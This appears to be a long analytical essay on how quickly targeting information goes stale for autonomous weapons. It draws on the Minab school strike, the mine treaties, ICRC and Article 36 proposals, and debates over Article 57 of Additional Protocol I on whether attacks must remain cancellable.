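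Some details in the reports conflict. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that CNN's sources said the data was more than ten years old. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that planners used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 showed the pitch and the play markings, so images from 2019 should have shown them too, unless their resolution was much lower. According to *СМИ* (Atalay and Mussa, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active missile base. A base next door would explain why there were missiles in the area, but not why one of them hit the school.

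#### A warning that somebody could sign away

Minab also differs from the other cases because the system had a check for old information. The software for developing targets flagged some records as needing fresh verification, and a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the strike list. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", which US officials have neither confirmed nor denied. If this is true, the commanders did not know about the school but had been warned that the information about the site had not been rechecked.

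The order in which analysts updated the records also mattered. Aydogan writes that they updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites for later. That order suits tracking changes in a target's position, but at Minab the building's use had changed.

American forces also moved quickly, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data, and much of the work of preparing target lists shrank from hours to several minutes. The hours saved were negligible compared with the age of information that was ten years out of date, but the faster pace may have affected whether anyone opened a recent image. The Los Angeles Times reports that some staff expected Maven to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, and a person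 familiar with the matter says the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

A specialist team might have asked the question instead. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. The officials who described the inquiry could not say whether a review would have been enough.

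The simplest check was to look at a recent satellite image before approving the site. If that takes an analyst 20 minutes, which is a guess, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or a little over one eight-hour shift for 40 analysts. Checking only the flagged records would take less time, though some sites would take far longer than 20 minutes. Even so, the planners chose when to start the war, so it is hard to believe they had no time for the check. In legal terms, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

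The people directing the attack may have had another chance to look again at the target after the first missile hit. Atalay and Mussa report that the school was hit twice, 40 minutes apart, though no official account confirms the interval. The research group Forensic Architecture and Sky News found that a second wave of strikes hit the neighbourhood while families and rescuers were still there, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*.

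### How far the cases apply to autonomous weapons

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. The comparison is limited because a Tomahawk flies to the target people give it, so the failure was in the judgement before launch. But an autonomous weapon also depends on such a judgement. A commander who used the same record to draw a search area around the "base" at Minab would have put the school inside it.

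The cases provide much less evidence about what happens after a weapon is activated. At Minab, the information was already ten years out of date, so an hour of searching would have added only an hour to its age. Only the Gaza accounts concern information that was accurate at first and became outdated within hours, which is the situation a searching weapon creates, and these accounts are the least documented.

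The inquiries also do not settle whether a weapon's own sensors would help. A weapon set to detect the heat pattern of a military vehicle should not have struck a school building, but it might well have struck a truck parked outside one. Software that recognises children might have detected the child in Kabul whom the analysts missed, or might have missed the child too, and none of the inquiries tested this.

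A planner also cannot calculate an error rate from these strikes, because they became public only because they killed civilians and because journalists or investigators kept asking. Nobody has published how many of the 1,000 first-day targets in Iran were based on records just as old, or how many of those records were still correct. Without those numbers, a planner cannot use Minab to show that a record is safe to use at five years old but not at ten.

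These cases are evidence against the idea that human approval is a safeguard in itself. Someone approved every one of these strikes, but approval without new information did not correct the error. At Minab the officers even had a warning in front of them, but it required only a signature. A planner who wants old information to stop an autonomous weapon has to ensure that the weapon cannot start until someone has checked the target again.

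## How to limit an operation before it starts

A commander who cannot stop a weapon after activation can still decide beforehand how long and where it may search, what kind of target it may attack and how many times it may strike. In the example, the order might allow the weapon to search the 4 km² until 15:20 and to strike one armoured vehicle. Such limits rule out strikes that would depend on the 14:00 survey after it has gone out of date, but they do not make the survey more accurate.

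ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains why the law makes limits important. Because the user does not choose the particular target, time or place of a strike, they must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody can do that for an open-ended search of a city, but it may be possible for an operation lasting half an hour over an empty valley.

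### From a rate to a time limit

The formula e^(−λt) gave the chance that nobody has entered the area after a time t. Solving it for t gives the longest time for which the survey is good enough:

t = −ln(1 − p) / λ

λ is again the average rate of arrivals, ln is the natural logarithm, and p is the tolerance, the highest chance of a change that the commander will accept. For small tolerances, p divided by λ is a close approximation and is easy to calculate mentally. A 10% tolerance at two arrivals an hour gives a twentieth of an hour, or three minutes.

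| Arrivals | 1% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 30% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two an hour | 18 seconds | 3.2 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| One in ten hours | 6 minutes | 63 minutes | 3.6 hours |

These times run from the survey at 14:00. At two arrivals an hour and a 10% tolerance, the survey expires at 14:03, before the search begins at 14:20, so even a short search would exceed the tolerance. At one arrival in ten hours, with the same tolerance, the survey stays valid until 15:03, which leaves 43 minutes for the search. A 63-minute timer started with the search would let the weapon run 20 minutes too long.

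Neither the formula nor IHL sets a percentage for the tolerance. The result also depends heavily on what the commander counts as a change. The 3.2-minute limit rests on the very strict assumption that one person anywhere in the 4 km² makes the survey useless. Suppose instead that only people within 50 metres of the vehicle matter, and that those who enter walk straight across the area in random directions. The chance that a given walker passes within 50 metres of the vehicle is then the circumference of the 50-metre circle divided by the perimeter of the area, or 314 metres divided by 8 km. The rate of relevant changes falls from two an hour to about one in 13 hours, and the 10% limit rises from 3.2 minutes to 80.

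The same survey of the same place could therefore justify a limit of three minutes or 80. The 80-minute limit falls to 16 minutes if there are five vehicles spaced well apart. It also depends on people crossing the village at random, but they follow roads and stop at buildings, where a crew would probably hide a vehicle.

### A large area at sea and a small one on land

Article 36 (2016) claimed that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, and the time limits can be used to test this. If one ship enters a 20 km by 20 km square of sea every ten hours on average, then at a 10% tolerance a survey of the square stays current for 63 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for the search area on land, which is one hundredth the size.

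The claim would hold for much larger areas too. If traffic crosses the boundary evenly, the number of arrivals grows with the length of the boundary, not with the area inside it. On land, two people an hour enter across the 8 km boundary, or one per kilometre every four hours. At sea, one ship enters across each kilometre of boundary every 800 hours. The square of sea would need sides of 400 km before ships entered it as often as people enter the 4 km² on land.

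These rates are invented, and different rates can reverse the result. If the box lies across a busy strait and six ships enter it every hour, a survey of it stays reliable for about one minute. Article 36's "may" is therefore right, because the result depends on the amount of traffic.

A large area also takes longer to observe. If a drone needs two minutes to film 4 km², it needs 200 minutes to film 400 km² at the same pace, and the first images will be more than three hours old when it finishes. The advantage of operating at sea depends on having a sensor, such as a ship's radar, that can cover the whole area at once.

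Information about the target may go out of date just as fast at sea. A warship starting from the middle of the box at 30 knots can leave it in 11 minutes. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, had the farthest-on circle built into it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a search pattern that covered the area the ship could have reached since launch. But a circle calculated from the time of launch is too small if the ship's last known position was already old by then.

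Under the boundary rule, shrinking the area on land also gains a planner little time. Reducing it from 2 km by 2 km to 1 km by 1 km halves the boundary and therefore the arrivals, but extends the time limit only from 3.2 to 6.3 minutes. If most people arrive by one road, moving the area away from that road would add more time than shrinking it.

### Target type and number of strikes

A limit on target type addresses another part of the judgement, whether the object the weapon finds is still a lawful target. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. A lorry that carries soldiers to the front, by contrast, is a military objective only while somebody uses it that way. The ICRC adds that a weapon that looks for utility trucks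 taken over by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks used by fleeing civilians.

A weapon can only apply a limit on target types through its target profile, which may cover more than the commander intends. Article 36 gives the example of land mines. A typical anti-personnel mine reacts to a weight of more than 10 kg, so a child or a goat can set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kg avoids most such cases, but a family car can still set it off. Narrower profiles reduce these mistakes but miss some real targets.

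Some designers would add a second profile for things that should prevent a strike, such as an ambulance. Article 36 worries that this would reverse the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, because civilians would have to match the profile to be protected. The paper suggests that commanders should leave such a feature out of their estimates of civilian harm, so that it can prevent a strike but never help to justify one. That seems a sensible compromise, although a commander who knows that the feature works may find it hard to ignore.

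Limits on the number of strikes matter because each additional strike makes an error more likely. If each strike has a 5% chance of hitting something the commander did not intend, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40% after ten strikes. The first strike may also bring rescuers into the street, and a commander who approved the second strike using the 14:00 survey has not considered them. The simplest remedy is to allow one strike per survey.

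Considering each strike separately is not always practical, and ICRC accepts that a commander may consider several together when they serve one finite attack, such as destroying the radars of a single air-defence system. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions shows that states can agree on a numerical limit. It exempts a weapon from its ban only if the weapon has fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to find and engage a single object. The American CBU-105, which CNAS describes, releases 40 small warheads that each search for an armoured vehicle, so it would not qualify for the exemption. The United States has not joined the convention.

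### Time limits in the law on mines

A contact mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since a ship sets it off without further human decision. According to *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*, a page in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, both sides' extensive use of sea mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 created pressure for rules to protect neutral trade. The resulting treaty, published online by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines have no such time limit, but they must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

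It makes sense to treat drifting mines differently from anchored ones, because information about their position goes out of date faster. An anchored mine stays where its crew put it, so they can mark the place on a chart, but a drifting mine can enter waters that nobody assessed. In a two-knot current it travels 3.7 km in an hour, so the time limit also limits the area it can endanger.

*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. The treaty covers only contact mines, not modern mines that respond to a ship without touching it. The study nevertheless finds that the treaty has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

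Amended Protocol II to the CCW (1996) sets periods for land mines, along with a required reliability. They apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and to those that soldiers lay outside fenced and monitored areas:

- No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

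If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after a month and up to ten after four months. If the rule gave only the 30-day period, a manufacturer would not know how many failures are acceptable, and a villager would not know how safe the field is on day 31.

But a judgement about who is in the area goes out of date long before 30 days have passed. At two arrivals an hour, 1,440 people would enter in that time. The time limits set in 1996 protect people who come back after the fighting, but do little for those who enter while the mines are meant to be active. According to the ICRC, most states decided that the restrictions did not go far enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

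### Limits in current proposals and policy

The proposals for autonomous weapons name the kinds of limit a commander should set but, unlike the mine treaties, give no numbers. The most systematic list comes from Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They divide the measures into three groups:

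- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, task, effects, duration and area, and provide for deactivation and a safe response to failures.
- Controls on the environment keep the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it operates.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

The user needs enough control to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and to limit them as IHL requires. Boulanin and colleagues want a combination of measures, and the arrival formula shows why controls on the environment are so useful. If guards turn back 19 of every 20 people who approach the search area, arrivals fall from two an hour to one in ten hours, and the 10% time limit rises from 3.2 minutes to 63. A timer cannot reduce the rate of arrivals because it only shortens the period in which people may arrive.

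An army can most easily post guards where it already controls the ground. Amended Protocol II relies on fences and military monitors to keep civilians away from some mines, but Article 36 points out that fences decay and monitors may have to flee. Article 36 also warns that armies may come to treat staying away as the civilians' responsibility.

The ICRC has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It would ban those that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the rest by target type, duration, area and number of engagements, and allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. UN drafts from 2025 and 2026 include similar limits. The ICRC also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them. Where that is not feasible, it wants the weapons to have a mechanism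 that makes them destroy or neutralise themselves.

Armed forces already apply many of these limits. The ICRC notes that they mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and that many of the weapons are fixed in place. It is concerned that swarms, AI and offensive loitering munitions (armed drones that wait or search over an area before they strike) are loosening these restraints.

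Since 2012, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required weapon systems to complete engagements in a time frame consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. The 2023 edition extended this requirement to geographic area and other operational constraints. A system that cannot comply must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has lost its link to the operator, it cannot get that input and must end the engagement.

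This clause helps to enforce a limit but not to choose one. A commander who plans a six-hour search of a town meets the requirement as long as the weapon stops after six hours. Only other parts of the directive, such as its call for appropriate human judgement, could rule that plan out.

The Pentagon nevertheless abandoned the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition for finding mobile missile launchers, because of this problem. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (about 160 km²), 40 times the area in the example. CNAS reports that tests succeeded but defence leaders never fielded it, because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link could have solved the problem by letting an operator renew the judgement, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

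### Trading one limit against another

Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a test that weighs the limits together. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, would have reviewers assess three things:

- Time is the longest possible gap between the moment when a person can no longer abort or divert the attack and the last moment when the weapon could strike.
- Geography covers the size of the area and what kind of place it is, so that open desert scores better than a few city blocks.
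- Discernment is how well the weapon can tell targets from other things, and how much it must establish before it strikes.

A weapon that does badly on one or two of these has to do well on the rest. Anti-personnel mines do badly on discernment and on time, since they may kill decades after they are laid. Cook thinks they would usually fail unless an army lays them where there are no civilians and removes them promptly. The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, does well because it flies for only a few minutes, thousands of feet up, towards a target the pilot has designated. He puts the ACTUV, a planned American vessel for hunting submarines that could reportedly operate for 90 days without human contact, between the two. Regular check-ins with an operator, a smaller patrol area or a narrower target profile would improve its score.

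The test rightly treats an hour over the ocean differently from an hour over a city. Its weakness is that it measures time from when control ends rather than from when somebody last observed the area. In the example, if the commander cannot recall the weapon after 14:15, Cook's gap is at most 65 minutes, but the survey may be 80 minutes old at the strike. With a target record like the one for Minab, the gap might be an hour or two and the information ten years old. The 1907 rule on drifting mines has the same weakness. Reviewers could correct for it by adding the information's age when control ends to the gap.

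The trade-offs also have limits. Excellent sensors may make up for a long search when the task is to identify a tank. They cannot show the commander that the enemy unit has surrendered, so they do not justify a longer gap for that kind of change.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes deciding in advance what an autonomous system may do, because some systems act too fast for a person to follow and others are so slow and uneventful that no one could stay alert. These limits would be recorded in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which records what treatment a patient wants if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. The simulation would slow down a fast system and speed up a slow one, so that people can examine its decisions at a pace they can follow.

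Drawing up a directive in advance would give commanders time to deliberate, but it could also lengthen the time between deliberation and the strike. Patients' advance directives have a related problem, because the illness they get may not be the one they imagined. Devitt offers a method for drawing up directives but does not specify operational limits, so each directive would have to set its own.

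Setting limits in advance seems most useful for rules that stay valid when the facts change. A directive written in January could forbid activation in June unless the latest survey is less than 10 minutes old, and require the search to end when that survey is 30 minutes old. A team can debate those figures calmly months ahead. Someone still has to supply the new survey on the day of the operation, and that step failed at Minab.

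### How long loitering munitions can stay up

The AMRAAM's rocket motor limits how long the missile can fly, even if nobody sets a time limit. This physical limit is much looser for loitering munitions. The Israeli Harpy searches for radars and dives into them. According to Cook, it can fly for up to two and a half hours, during which no operator controls it. The newer Harpy NG can fly for up to nine hours.

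The table shows how rare relevant changes would have to be for a judgement to hold over each system's full endurance, at a 10% tolerance. This generously assumes that someone observed the area at the moment control ended.

| System | Reported endurance | Average time between changes must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 24 hours |
| Harpy NG | 9 hours | 3.6 days |
| ACTUV | 90 days | 2.3 years |

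At two arrivals an hour, the limit is 3.2 minutes. The Harpy could stay up 47 times that long, and the Harpy NG about 170 times. Even at one arrival every ten hours, the Harpy NG could stay up more than eight times as long as the limit at that rate.

These figures show what the machines can do, not necessarily how armed forces use them. Article 36 distinguishes a vehicle's range and endurance from the space and time in which its sensors can trigger force. A Harpy NG could fly or wait for eight hours with its attack function off and search for only ten minutes, although someone would need to observe the area again before the search began. A longer search is also easier to justify for its targets, because a military radar stays a military object, but the people living nearby may still come and go twice an hour.

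### Whether fixed limits are arbitrary

Any single numerical limit will be too strict in some places and too lax in others. Suppose a treaty allowed every autonomous weapon to search for 60 minutes after a fresh survey. The chance that someone enters the area during that time is under 10% if one person arrives every ten hours on average, but 86% if two arrive every hour. Article 36 concedes that numerical caps on the amount of force are "perhaps inevitably arbitrary" and prefers to leave the limits to a general duty on commanders.

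Commanders can avoid the problem by setting a limit for each operation, as in the calculations above. The limit then depends on the traffic, the age of the survey and what counts as a relevant change. Cook makes a similar defence against the objection that states would exploit the grey areas in his test. He replies that the law of war already relies on vague standards, including the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage.

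Flexible limits can be abused. The person who estimates the arrival rate is often the person who wants to attack, and a convenient estimate can extend the limit from three minutes to an hour. A fixed limit is harder to manipulate. For example, a factory can test whether a drifting mine becomes harmless within an hour, and an inspector can check this without knowing anything about the sea where a crew will lay it.

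States could agree on a maximum time limit for each class of weapon and require commanders to set a shorter one when circumstances call for it. The maximum would be somewhat arbitrary, and commanders under pressure might use it as the default. To guard against that, commanders could record in the order the time of the last observation, how fast they assumed conditions would change and how much change they would accept, so that a reviewer not involved in the attack could recalculate the limit.

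## Whether the law requires that an attack can be stopped

If a bus full of civilians stops beside the vehicles at 14:30, a time limit of 15:20 will not prevent a strike at 14:55. Whether the commander must be able to stop the weapon depends mainly on two articles of Additional Protocol I.

### The rules that depend on time

| Provision | What it requires | When it applies | Matching rule in the ICRC's study of customary law |
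|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage | "in the circumstances ruling at the time" | 8 |
| Article 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians | Throughout military operations | 15 |
| Article 57(2)(a) | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and not launch a disproportionate attack | Before the attack | 16–18 |
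| Article 57(2)(b) | If it becomes apparent that the target has special protection or is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, attackers must cancel or suspend the attack | Until the attack is over | 19 |

The ICRC illustrates Article 52(2) with a hotel that temporarily houses troops. The hotel stops being a military objective once the troops have left and destroying it no longer offers an advantage.

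Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are military objectives. An ICRC draft would have required planners to ensure this, but states thought that unrealistic, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). An attacker who does everything feasible and is still mistaken has therefore not broken the rule. But the effort must continue until the strike. Under the British manual, commanders are to keep reviewing their target lists, because an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective once the formation moves.

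The United States, Israel, India and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, still applies to them. The ICRC's 2005 study found a customary counterpart for every provision in the table. The United States has criticised the study's methods, so the findings do not settle which rules it accepts. The customary rule in the study requires parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, while Article 57(2)(b) has no such qualification. States outside the Protocol are therefore under a less strict rule, although it is hard to read the treaty as requiring the impossible.

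The written rules are less strict for a weapon that searches for and attacks ships far from shore. Quéguiner points out in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that Article 57(4) requires only "all reasonable precautions" for operations at sea or in the air. He adds that customary law certainly contains more detailed duties.

### How much doubt should hold an attacker back

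Old information usually leaves doubt about whether a target is still lawful rather than proving that it isn't, and countries disagree about how much doubt is too much. According to Sari, Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain want reasonable certainty. The United States asks for a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. At the strict end, a 1987 ICRC commentary says attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, a standard that many lawyers reject as unworkable.

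The formula for ageing information shows how much these standards differ. Suppose the 14:00 survey correctly showed soldiers using a warehouse, and warehouses in this area change use about once every ten hours.

- The chance that the soldiers are still there falls to 50% after 6.9 hours. By the Norwegian standard, the survey alone would support an attack until almost 21:00.
- If reasonable certainty meant 90%, which is only an assumption, the survey would support an attack until 15:03.
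- If any doubt above 1% counted as more than slight, the survey would expire at 14:06, two minutes before it even reached the commander.

Sari thinks it is wrong to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do. A person weighing up a particular strike can judge certainty that way, but if a weapon does the matching, someone has to set its threshold before launch, without knowing which strike it will apply to.

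### The case for a duty to keep the ability to cancel

In its 2016 paper, the organisation Article 36 cites Article 57(2)(b) to support its claim that there should be a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack. It argues that a person's judgement of each attack is useless if nobody can act on it, so some form of control system has to transmit the person's decision to the weapon in time.

The drafting history gives this some support. Sari notes that the ICRC's 1973 draft gave separate duties to the people who launch an attack, because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong and the situation might have changed completely since. The drafters evidently expected somebody to check the situation again between the plan and the strike. A bomber crew can do this as they approach. In the example, the crew activates the weapon at 14:15, and if they lose contact with it then, nobody can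 check again at 14:55.

Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, similarly says that the precautions require the parties to take account of changes on the ground and not rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm.

The most demanding version comes from *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a briefing for the Geneva Academy, a centre for research on IHL and human rights. Brehm calls for human control over every individual attack to be active and constant, which she defines as continuous or at least frequent and periodic. She says commanders must also limit each attack in time and space, so that they can recognise changing circumstances and adjust the operation in time. On this view, a limit serves partly to keep an operation small enough for a person to follow, so a 60-minute timer on a weapon that nobody can see or reach would not be enough.

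Brehm's key messages do not define "frequent". If two civilians an hour entered the area, a commander with a 10% tolerance would need to look again every 3.2 minutes, or about 19 times during the hour's search. If one civilian entered every ten hours, a single look at the start would cover the whole search. A fixed interval between looks would therefore have the same weakness as a fixed time limit.

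Brehm also argues for control because the body of law that applies to the weapon can change, a reason missing from the other arguments. IHL sometimes allows attackers to target people or objects because they belong to a category, such as enemy tanks. Human rights law, which governs policing, very rarely allows this, and Brehm wants a human to be personally and continuously involved whenever a weapon applies force outside the conduct of hostilities. If the fighting in the example ends at 14:40 and soldiers take over police work in the district, an order to destroy vehicles on sight may lose its legal basis, and someone has to be able to withdraw it.

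### The case against

Article 57 does not expressly require attackers to keep the ability to cancel an attack. They must cancel when it "becomes apparent" that something is wrong, which can be read to mean that the duty never arises if nothing becomes apparent to anyone. Horowitz and Scharre's objection to ICRAC, that nobody can recall a thrown rock, also has legal weight. Armies have fired shells and unguided rockets for generations, and states have not treated these weapons as unlawful on the ground that they cannot be recalled.

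Some governments and lawyers have defended the existing rules more generally. According to Brehm, Britain told the CCW in 2016 that IHL could deal with growing automation. She also cites the US law of war manual for the point that no rule specifically prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons, and lists the American lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who wrote in 2013, among the opponents of a ban. These positions do not settle whether the law requires that an attack can be stopped, because a lawyer can reject a ban and still think that some weapons must have a stop. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to end the engagement or seek further input, but that is department policy and not an admission that international law requires it.

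The argument from "becomes apparent" has the awkward result of rewarding ignorance. A commander who keeps a drone over the area may learn about the bus at 14:30 and have to call off the strike, but could avoid that duty by sending the drone home earlier.

Other parts of Article 57 close most of this gap. The duty of constant care lasts throughout the operation. The duty to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm covers the munition and arguably the arrangements around it, including whether the drone stays. If the unit has a munition with a data link that would work and help to spare civilians, the commander needs a reason to choose one without it. Sari argues similarly that people must do any part of verification that they can feasibly do with more confidence than a machine, other things being equal. But he also thinks that a capable machine may do all of it if waiting for a person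 would destroy the military advantage and the likely harm does not outweigh the benefit.

### A shell, a cruise missile and an hour's search

The two positions are easier to compare using specific weapons. Suppose nobody can contact any of the three weapons below after launch, and two civilians an hour enter the area around each target. The flight times are assumptions, and the cruise missile's is based on flying 800 km at 880 km/h.

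| Weapon | Time during which nobody can stop it | Chance that someone enters during that time | Attacker knows the exact target at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 30 seconds | 2% | Yes |
| Cruise missile | 55 minutes | 84% | Yes |
| Searching weapon | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 86% | No |

If attackers had to be able to cancel an attack until impact, every shell would be unlawful, because a shell cannot be stopped once it is fired. Article 36 says only that a system operating for longer "may" need a way to intervene. With artillery, the duty to suspend an attack still applies between shells. If a battery plans to fire ten rounds, one a minute, and an observer sees an ambulance arrive after the third, the officers must not fire the other seven.

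The cruise missile is a difficult case for both sides. It is almost as bad as the searching weapon if time is the only test, yet states have used cruise missiles for decades without it being generally claimed that they are illegal. The missile's defenders can reply that the attacker knows which building it will hit. Planners can study that building, watch it until launch and choose an hour when it is usually empty. This reduces the number of civilians they should expect to be there, but it doesn't protect a family that arrives ten minutes after launch.

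Newer Tomahawks have a satellite link that lets operators redirect them in flight. If an operator learns after 30 minutes that the building is full of children, the operator has 25 minutes left to divert the missile, and the duty to cancel plainly applies. An armed force therefore has to do more under the same legal text as its equipment improves. Firing an older missile without a link also becomes harder to justify when a newer one is available.

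The commander cannot study the target's surroundings before launching the searching weapon, because the weapon has yet to find the target. This makes a link more valuable than it is for a missile flying to a known location, but it may also be harder to provide. Hills can block the signal, the enemy may jam it, and a transmission can give away the weapon's position. Even when a link is not feasible, a shorter search, an area without civilians or a different weapon might be. If none of them is, and the commander cannot estimate the civilian harm that might occur at any point in the hour, the rule on proportionality gives no basis for a launch.

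So the Protocol seems to require commanders to keep the ability to cancel an attack when they feasibly can and when it would make a difference to civilians, but it does not seem to contain a general duty to keep every weapon recallable. The requirement will rarely apply to a shell but will often apply to a weapon that spends an hour searching for a target.

### How long one attack lasts

The duty to cancel applies to an "attack", so it also depends on when an attack begins and ends. Suppose the weapon in the example is authorised for several strikes and hits vehicles at 14:30, 14:55 and 15:10. Lawyers could count the attacks in at least three ways.

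| Reading | Number of attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| An attack begins when the weapon releases force | 3 | Seconds each, from 14:30, 14:55 and 15:10 |
| Each strike is an attack that began at activation | 3, overlapping | 15, 40 and 55 minutes, all from 14:15 |
| The whole operation is one attack | 1 | 65 minutes, from 14:15 to 15:20 |

Sari attributes the first reading to the legal scholar Diego Mauri. This reading keeps every attack small, but it means that there is no attack to cancel during the search and that no person takes part when an attack begins. Sari also cites the scholar Jonathan Kwik, who thinks such a narrow reading would in effect rule out autonomous weapons. The duty of constant care would still apply during the search, because it covers military operations and not just attacks.

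The ICRC prefers the second reading and points to the law on mines, where several of the rules usually applied to attacks take effect when soldiers lay the mine. If all three attacks have been under way since 14:15, the duty to cancel covers the entire search. The commander must also judge all three strikes before activation, when the survey is at most 15 minutes old. By the last strike, it is 70 minutes old.

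On the third reading, one early judgement covers every strike, so the military advantage of one strike can offset the civilian harm of another. Suppose the first strike destroys a command vehicle with no civilians near it, and the third destroys an almost worthless truck and kills a family. The third strike is disproportionate on its own, but the value of the command vehicle may make the total acceptable if the strikes are judged together. The ICRC notes that some states do assess military advantage for an attack "as a whole", though they would not necessarily treat an hour's search as one attack.

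Article 36 warns about the same effect on a larger scale. If commanders judged the legality of a campaign as a whole, they might find it permissible because of its broad expected results, even though it contained many individual violations. Article 36 also doubts that national weapon reviews could prevent the stretching. Reviewers check whether an army can use a new weapon within the rules on attacks, and that check becomes much weaker if the weapon changes what people count as an attack.

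The case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, raised the question of whether attacks could be lawful because of the kind of zone in which they took place. According to Sari, the appeal judges at an international tribunal held in 2009 that attackers must instead distinguish civilians from combatants case by case. This counts against making one judgement for a whole district, but it sets no limit on how long one case may last. Sari also cites a 2021 SIPRI report that left open how long an assessment remains valid after activation and whether anyone has to keep it up to date.

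### Target selection in several stages

Sari argues that armed forces select targets in stages, whereas much of this dispute assumes that somebody selects a target at one moment. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, analysts find a possible target and build a file on it, others check the quality of the intelligence, and a legal review determines whether the target is lawful. A commander then approves it. Immediately before the strike, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one in the file. The legal review examines the file and may take place weeks before the strike. For fleeting targets, a single team may do all of this within minutes.

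Sari divides the duty of verification into four parts, which people and machines can share. His main example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radars.

| Part of verification | Who does it with a Harpy |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | People before launch, and the weapon's sensors during the search |
| Assessing its reliability | People set the required match in advance, and the weapon applies it |
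| Deciding whether the target is lawful | People, who decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives |
| Identifying the individual target | The weapon, when it matches a signal to its library |

The last part cannot take place at activation, because no individual radar has been found by then. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the verification in advance, whereas the ICRC holds that people must make all the legal assessments before they activate the weapon. In his view, the ICRC has to accept either that every autonomous weapon is unlawful or that machines may carry out some of these assessments, though it wants neither.

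ICRC could reply that a person can sometimes know enough about every member of a class without knowing which one will turn up. For example, if the only things that fly at a ship faster than sound in a certain sea are enemy missiles, its captain can judge them all before switching on the defences. This reply works for narrow classes in empty places, but it fails in the village, where the commander knows in advance what a military vehicle is but not who will be standing next to it.

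Sari and Article 36 both deny that one early judgement can be enough for every later strike. Article 36 infers that a person must judge each attack, whereas Sari infers that some of the judging happens after activation, by whatever combination of people and machines can do it well enough. Sari's view avoids stretching a single attack over an hour, but it could allow something similar. A commander might authorise a week's search on the ground that the weapon will verify each vehicle separately. Each identification would be up to date, but the commander's judgement that the strikes were worthwhile might be six days old.

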